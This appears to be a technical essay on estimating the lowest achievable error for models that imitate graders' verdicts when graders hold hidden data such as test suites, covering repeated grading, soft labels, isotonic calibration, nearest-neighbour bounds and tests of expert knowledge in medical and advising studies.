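No study described here isolates the lowest error a model can reach. Shum and colleagues never gave SWE-RM the tests. Ugare and Chandra showed their models the tests, but had no version that hid only the tests and kept the project's files and the reasoning method the same. The checklist study and the experiment by Mohsin and colleagues show that better methods reduce error, but not how far error could fall.

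A suitable comparison would start with new fixes from private projects, so that neither the coding agents nor the imitators could have memorized them. Researchers would train two groups of imitators on the same verdicts. One group would receive the issue, the patch and the project's files, and the other would also receive the tests. Researchers would increase the model size and the amount of training data for both groups until neither change reduced the log loss. They would also run each test suite repeatedly to measure the grader noise.

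For the group that sees the tests, the floor is the grader noise, so its avoidable loss can be measured. For the group that doesn't see them, the final loss is only an upper bound on the floor, because a better model might infer more about the tests. Several developers could therefore write separate test suites from the issue and the project alone, and each patch could be run against all of them to estimate its pass probability. A patch that passed seven out of ten suites would get an estimate of 0.7, with a typical error of about 14 percentage points.

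These developers would also have to resemble the people who wrote the original tests. In the `nthroot_mod` task, the original tests covered two other issues because the same developers had fixed all three together. Outsiders who read only one issue would be unlikely to test for the other two, so their test suites would agree with one another too often and the estimated floor would be too low.

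## Estimating the floor for a real grader

Two fresh test suites per patch are enough to estimate the average floor over all patches, even though estimating the pass probability of a single patch takes many. The same method works for any grader whose hidden data can be redrawn.

### Grading each case twice

Take a case with visible input x, draw the hidden data Z for it twice, independently, and grade the case once with each draw. Each verdict is a pass with probability η. The two disagree if one is a pass and the other a fail, which has probability η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η). The average of η(1 − η) over all cases is the squared-error floor, so

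squared-error floor = ½ × (share of cases on which the two verdicts disagree)

In the running example, only type B submissions can get two different verdicts. They make up 30% of submissions and pass with probability 0.6, so their two verdicts disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. That is 14.4% of all submissions, and the floor is half that, 0.072. Estimating the floor from the disagreement rate doesn't require reading the code, sorting the submissions into types or training a model. With 1,000 submissions, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.006.

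The new hidden data must be drawn from the same distribution as the original data, given the visible input. Suppose again that the exercise text hints at whether the suite includes the empty-list test, so that type B passes with probability 0.3 or 0.9, depending on the hint. The true squared-error floor for an imitator that reads the text is 0.045. Drawing the second suite from the whole pool of exercises, regardless of what the text implies about the tests, would give an estimate of 0.072.

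Regrading with the same Z measures only grader noise. The flaky grader, for example, times out and returns "fail" on one run in twenty. Two runs of the same suite disagree on 6.5% of submissions, and runs of two different suites disagree on 19.5%. Under squared error, halving these rates gives 0.032 for the noise and 0.097 for the whole floor. The difference, 0.065, comes from the hidden data. The subtraction uses the law of total variance, the squared-error counterpart of the chain-rule identity.

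A second human grader brings different standards as well as different information. The comparison is right if the imitator has to predict the verdict of whichever grader is on duty, because the grader's identity is then part of Z, but it overstates the floor if the imitator knows who the grader is.

### Why a few repeats understate the Bayes error

The disagreement rate confines the Bayes error to a range but doesn't determine it. A tempting way to get a single figure is to grade each submission m times, treat the share of passes as η, and average min(η, 1 − η). In the running example, the average result would be:

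| Fresh suites per submission | Estimated Bayes error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 7.2% |
| 3 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 10.6% |
| 50 | 11.9% |
| True value | 12% |

With one verdict per submission, every share is 0 or 1, so the estimate is zero for any grader. More verdicts per submission improve the estimate, but it stays too low on average because shares that are too high and shares that are too low don't cancel out. If η is 0.6, a share of 0.8 lowers the minimum from 0.4 to 0.2, while a share of 0.4 leaves it at 0.4.

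*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, by Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, limits the size of this bias. At an input with pass probability η, the average shortfall is at most

η(1 − η) / (m |2η − 1|)

and never more than √(π/2m). The first limit shrinks as 1/m, but it is useless when η is close to one half, where only the second and slower limit applies. For type B and 50 suites, the first limit is 0.024, so the overall estimate can be at most 0.7 percentage points too low. The actual shortfall is about 0.1 points.

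The new bound on the bias is much tighter than the previous one when the classes are well separated. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 votes per image, the previous bound was 55.7 percentage points. The new bound is 0.28 points, assuming that the Bayes error is no higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing classifier.

The estimate from repeated verdicts is still useful because we know it is too low on average. The error rate of any imitator on new cases is too high, so the two figures together give a range for the floor. In the running example, with ten suites per submission and a good imitator, that range would be 10.6% to 12%, which is narrow enough for most purposes.

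### Soft labels

A soft label is a probability assigned to a case instead of a verdict, such as the share of annotators who would pass it or a reviewer's stated confidence. If the soft labels equal η exactly, the average of min(η, 1 − η) is an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* notes that this method doesn't need the inputs, so a hospital could share a list of probabilities and keep the patients' records private. With 10,000 exact soft labels, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true Bayes error at least 95% of the time.

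When a grader has seen hidden data, the soft labels have to come from someone who hasn't seen it. A marking program that has run the tests gives only probabilities of 0 or 1, so the estimated floor is zero. An examiner with the answer key may give probabilities almost as extreme. Both sets of probabilities are conditional on X and Z together, so they measure grader noise.

People or models that see only X can supply probabilities, but these may be distorted. Suppose a cautious reviewer rates types A, B and C at 0.9, 0.55 and 0.1 instead of 1, 0.6 and 0. The estimated floor then rises from 12% to 20.5%. An overconfident reviewer would lower it.

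Calibration alone doesn't make the estimate accurate, because a perfectly calibrated forecast can still ignore most of X. Calibration only requires that outcomes forecast at 0.6, for example, occur 60% of the time. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes that never overlap, so the Bayes error is zero. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the Bayes error estimated from those forecasts is 50%.

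Perfectly calibrated soft labels give another upper bound on the Bayes error. Each forecast is then the average of η over the cases that share it, so the estimate equals the error rate of someone who guesses from the forecasts, which is at least the Bayes error. The bound is tight only if the forecasts separate the cases where η is above 1/2 from those where it is below.

Ushio and colleagues propose isotonic calibration, which needs one real verdict per case as well as the soft label:

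1. Sort the cases by soft label, from lowest to highest.
2. Replace the soft labels with a sequence that never decreases and is as close as possible to the verdicts in squared error. In practice, this means averaging neighbouring verdicts wherever they are out of order.
3. Average min(η, 1 − η) over the new sequence.

For example, if five sorted cases have the verdicts 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third are out of order. Replacing both with their average gives 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, and the estimated Bayes error is (½ + ½)/5 = 20%. This is also the lowest error rate that any single cut-off on the soft labels could achieve on these cases.

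Isotonic calibration can repair distorted soft labels if they rank the cases in the same order as η. The Bayes predictor predicts "pass" when η is at least one half, so some cut-off on correctly ordered soft labels gives the same predictions, whatever their values. The cautious reviewer's ratings of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.1 are in the right order, so the method would recover a figure close to 12% from a large sample. In the worst case allowed by the theory, the estimate's error shrinks as n to the power −1/3, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

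The result tends to be too low with a small sample, because the method in effect picks the best cut-off after seeing the verdicts. If the order is wrong, a large sample makes the result too high. In simulations by Ushio and colleagues, the estimates were almost indistinguishable from the truth when fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order and the soft labels had no further noise. But a reviewer who can't tell type A from type B gets far more pairs wrong than that, and recalibration can't add the missing distinction.

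For real data, nobody knows the true floor, so researchers can't check an estimator against it as they can in a simulation. Ushio and colleagues used a test called FeeBee, from Renggli and colleagues, which changes the floor by a known amount. It replaces each verdict with a coin flip with probability ρ. If the original Bayes error is e, the new one is

ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)e

If half of a grader's verdicts were replaced with coin flips, a Bayes error of 12% would rise to 31%. A good estimator should track this change, and FeeBee penalizes estimates outside the range consistent with a known classifier's error rate. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling were among the best methods on most of the datasets. Isotonic calibration fits a nondecreasing sequence, while Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Binning the soft labels worked only with a suitable number of bins.

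FeeBee can detect a bad estimator, but it can't confirm that an estimate of the original floor is right. An estimator that started from any wrong value between zero and the classifier's error rate, and then adjusted it correctly for the coin flips, would get a perfect score.

### Nearest neighbours

Most archives contain one verdict per case and no soft labels. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that a similar case can substitute for a second grading. Their nearest-neighbour rule predicts that a new case will get the same verdict as the most similar old one. As the archive grows, the nearest old case becomes more like the new one, and its pass probability approaches the new case's, η. The probability that the prediction is wrong therefore approaches 2η(1 − η), the rate at which two independent gradings of the same case disagree.

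Let R be the error rate of this rule with an unlimited archive. At each input, let m be the smaller of η and 1 − η. Then 2m(1 − m) is at least m, because 1 − m is at least one half, so R is at least the Bayes error e. The curve 2m(1 − m) is concave, so R is at most 2e(1 − e). Solving for e gives

½(1 − √(1 − 2R)) ≤ e ≤ R

In the running example R is 14.4%, which gives the range of 7.8% to 14.4%.

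The argument holds only if η changes smoothly with the measure of similarity and the archive is large enough to contain close matches. Neither condition is safe to assume for code or essays. For example, two functions may differ only in a line that checks for an empty list, which could change the grade. If the measure of similarity doesn't distinguish type A from type B, the rule's error rate is 20.4% and the range becomes 11.5% to 20.4%. That range barely contains the true value, and in ProbabilityBench the ranges often didn't contain it.

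More data fixes this problem only slowly when the input has many features. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) reports error ranges for the best nearest-neighbour estimators in simulations. In one set of simulations, with 2,500 cases per group, the range was nearly four times as wide for 14 features as for 2. Increasing the number of cases per group from 1,000 to 2,500 narrowed the range for 14 features by only a quarter. A submission of a few hundred lines has far more than 14 features that could matter.

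Hidden data creates a further problem, because neighbouring cases may share the same Z. The same test suite grades every attempt at a software task, and the attempt most similar to a given patch is usually another attempt at the same task. If each exercise in the running example had a single suite, two type B submissions to the same exercise would always get the same verdict. The estimated floor would then be zero, although the Bayes error on a new exercise would still be 12%. Using only neighbours from other tasks avoids this, but those neighbours are less similar.

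Ushio and colleagues note that a later estimator by Noshad and colleagues estimates the Bayes error itself instead of a range, but its user must know limits on how densely the cases of each class can be packed.

### Training an imitator with and without the hidden data

An imitator's expected log loss on new cases is an upper bound on H(Y|X), and a better imitator gives a tighter bound. But a measured average can fall below the floor by luck. Training twenty imitators and reporting the lowest test loss favors lucky results, so the imitator should be chosen on one set of cases and its loss measured on another. The test cases should also come from tasks the imitator never trained on, because it may otherwise have learned those tasks' suites from past verdicts.

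To estimate the hidden data's share of the floor, researchers can train a second imitator that also receives Z, then subtract its log loss from that of the first. Like a judge's gain from a reference answer, the difference can err either way, because both losses are only upper bounds. The true share in the running example is 0.291 bits. Two classes of model show how far off the estimate can be, even with unlimited training data:

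| What the models can do | Loss without the suite | Loss with the suite | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can never trace what the code does with an empty list | 0.488 | 0.305 | 0.183 |
| Can trace it only when a test shows them the case | 0.488 | 0 | 0.488 |

The gain in the first row is too small because the model can use the fact that the suite contains the empty-list test but can't identify which submissions will fail it. In the second row, the test supplies missing information but also hints at where to look in the code, which a model better at reading code would have worked out alone, so the gain is too large.

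Grading each case twice with the same Z can expose the first problem. If the verdicts always agree, the grader has no noise, and an imitator with all the hidden data should reach a loss of zero, so a loss of 0.305 bits means it is using the suite badly. This check doesn't work for the imitator without the suite, because its lowest possible loss is unknown.

A training loss that stays flat, for however long, doesn't prove that the floor is above zero. To prove that, someone has to draw Z again and see the verdict change.

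### Testing whether experts know more than the record

A doctor's hidden data may include a conversation with the patient, which nobody can redraw or give to a model. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, found a way to test for such information without observing it. They compare the expert's verdict with a later outcome, such as whether the patient turned out to need treatment. Call the outcome O. If the expert's verdict Y adds nothing to the recorded data X, then among cases with the same X the verdict is unrelated to the outcome, and I(Y;O|X) is zero. The test looks for evidence against that:

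1. Find pairs of cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count how often the expert's verdicts disagree with the outcomes across all the pairs.
3. Within each pair, swap the two verdicts with probability one half, and count the disagreements again. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Find the share of the shuffled datasets in which the verdicts fit the outcomes at least as well as the real ones did, splitting ties at random. A very small share is evidence that the expert used something outside X.

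If the expert had used only X, the two verdicts in a pair could equally well have been reversed, so swapping them would make no systematic difference. This reasoning is exact when both cases in each pair have identical recorded data. With looser matches, the expert might have reacted to the recorded differences, and the test can give false alarms.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals. X was the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that includes blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The verdict was the doctor's decision to admit or discharge. The outcome was bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

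The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome, so their decisions matched the outcomes just 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have matched 79% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the doctors' caution, since they admitted 99% of the patients who had a bad outcome and the rule would have admitted 73%. But admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 98% of them and still matched the outcomes slightly more often than the doctors did, at 60%.

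The test nevertheless found strong evidence that the doctors knew something the score did not include. The two patients in each pair had identical inputs, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row:

| Pairs | Pairs in which a swap changes the doctors' accuracy | Of these, pairs in which it makes them worse | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
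| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

A swap matters only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes. Among 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, 44 met both conditions, and in 42 of them the doctor had admitted the patient who went on to have the bad outcome. Random guessing would have picked the right patient in about 22. A doctor might learn by asking, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but don't count towards the score.

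The main weakness is that a doctor's decision can affect the outcome. Urgent treatment in hospital counts as a bad outcome, and a patient at home can't receive it. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on that treatment, and that the data include patients who came back to the hospital. This reduces the problem, but they still list it as a limitation.

The test reveals little about individual patients. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients into groups with identical inputs. Even with only nine inputs, there were 669 groups, most with a handful of patients. The doctors' extra information was detectable on average, but the groups were too small to show which patients benefited from it.

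The 2024 paper therefore also groups patients whom a chosen class of models, such as small decision trees, cannot distinguish. This gives larger groups but a weaker conclusion. If doctors can distinguish patients within such a group, they may have extra information, or they may just be using the recorded data better than the models do.

### Knowing more is different from being hard to predict

The expertise test asks whether the doctor's verdict carries information about the patient's outcome beyond X. An imitator's floor depends on how predictable the verdict is from X. Four imaginary doctors show that the two questions can have different answers:

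| How the doctor decides | Floor for an imitator | Does the verdict add information about the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the recorded data exactly | Zero | No |
| Flips a coin in borderline cases | Above zero | No |
| Asks about blood thinners | Above zero | Yes |
| Asks about an irrelevant symptom and acts on the answer | Above zero | No |

Evidence of expertise implies a positive floor. Any information the verdict adds about the outcome beyond X must come from the part of the verdict that X doesn't determine, so H(Y|X) is at least I(Y;O|X). If the verdict doesn't affect the outcome, and the two are related only through X and Z, then I(Y;Z|X) is also at least I(Y;O|X). In that case the hidden data contribute to the floor, not just the doctor's inconsistency. The emergency-room result supports this conclusion for an imitator that receives only the nine inputs.

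If the test finds nothing, the floor could still have any value, because the doctor may be acting on irrelevant information or at random.

A tiny p-value doesn't mean a high floor either. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, so an imitator that always predicted "admit" would be wrong about only 14% of their decisions in this sample. The Bayes error for imitating them is therefore at most about 14%, however valuable their private knowledge is.

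### Experts who try to change the outcome

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to college advisers, whose job is to influence the outcome. Georgia State University had randomly assigned some new students to an intensive advising programme, in which software flagged students at risk. The advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of action they took at each meeting. After cleaning, the data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

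The researchers paired students with similar records, swapped the advisers' actions within each pair, and checked whether the real actions were more closely related to later results than the swapped ones. They also looked for negative relations, because advisers may direct an action at students who are in trouble for reasons the record doesn't show. Such an action would be associated with worse results even if it helped.

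Five kinds of action were significantly related to grades in the same term or enrolment in the next. Helping a student develop a degree plan and recommending a schedule were associated with better results. Asking a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule and discussing problems with progress towards a degree were associated with worse results. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, and the researchers conclude that about two thirds of actions were "potentially" targeted with expert knowledge.

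That figure is a generous upper estimate. It counts every action of each kind that had a statistically significant relation, although the relation may come from a minority of those actions. The corrected p-values were also between 0.04 and 0.05, just below the usual threshold.

More fundamentally, when an action can affect the result, a relation between the two has several possible explanations. The advice may have worked equally well for everyone, or the students who asked for a schedule may have already planned to return. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no amount of data on records, actions and results can separate expert targeting from such alternatives without further assumptions. They therefore also read the advisers' notes. One example describes a student who got a timetable with classrooms close together because a medical condition made long walks difficult.

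The result also depends heavily on what counts as X. In the study, X was what the university knew when students enrolled, plus the current semester. An adviser who looked up last term's grades would therefore appear to have private information, even though an imitator could easily be given the same grades.

### Asking what the data lacked

Interviews can help explain a model's errors, just as the advisers' notes help explain a statistical result. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) starts from a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict children's school grades at age 15. The competitors could train their models on 2,121 children, with 12,942 pieces of survey data about each child's life up to age 9. The best model explained only 19% of the variation in grades among children outside the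 training data.

The interviewers visited 40 families and held 114 interviews. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction, along with some it had predicted well. The main interviewer in each case didn't know the grades or the prediction, to reduce the risk of steering the conversation towards an explanation. The interviews pointed to three ways in which the recorded data fell short:

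- **Events after the last survey.** Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He had moved his online schooling to the basement that term and was playing video games.
- **Facts that nobody recorded.** Lola reported 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. An elderly neighbour and her grandparents had looked after her while her mother was in difficulty.
- **Answers that were too coarse.** Hennessey had said at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. The relationship was violent, and her average was 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

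These stories show what kind of information was missing but not how much of the error it caused. The best model's error is an upper bound on the floor, and with so many features and so few children, much of that error may have been avoidable. Lundberg and colleagues expect the avoidable part to be large. It is also easy to find a convincing story afterwards. To show that the basement raised the floor, we would need to know how often children with the same record as Charles had a similar term, and how their grades turned out. The interviews did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

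The approach would suit graders well, because a grader can often say what decided a verdict. Researchers could take the verdicts that an imitator got wrong with high confidence and ask the graders for their reasons. If the reason was visible in X, the error was avoidable. If it was in a private file, the file is a candidate for Z, and researchers could test how much the file matters by swapping in a different one and grading again. For a software grader, they could find the reason by reading the failed test.

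### The methods compared

| Method | Data needed | What it estimates | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade twice with new Z | Two verdicts per case, with Z drawn afresh given X | Squared-error floor | None; too low if the new Z are too alike |
| Grade twice with the same Z | Two verdicts per case | Grader noise, in squared error | None |
| Average min(η, 1 − η) over shares of passes | Several verdicts per case, each with new Z | Bayes error | Too low |
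| Exact soft labels | True η for each case | Bayes error | None |
| Distorted soft labels | Probabilities from someone who sees only X | Bayes error | Too high if underconfident, too low if overconfident |
| Perfectly calibrated soft labels | Forecasts that match observed frequencies | Bayes error | Too high, unless they separate the cases that matter |
| Isotonic calibration | Soft labels and one verdict per case | Bayes error | Too low in small samples; too high if the order is wrong |
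| Nearest neighbours | One verdict per case and a measure of similarity | Range for the Bayes error | Usually too high; too low if neighbours share Z |
| Imitator's log loss on new cases | Many verdicts for training and testing | H(Y\|X) | Too high |
| Gain from adding Z to an imitator | The same, with Z recorded | I(Y;Z\|X) | Either |
| Expertise test | Verdicts, later outcomes and closely matched cases | Whether I(Y;O\|X) is above zero | Gives no size; false alarms if matches are loose or verdicts affect outcomes |
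| Interviews about errors | Access to graders or to the people concerned | What X lacks | Gives no size; tends to find a story for every error |
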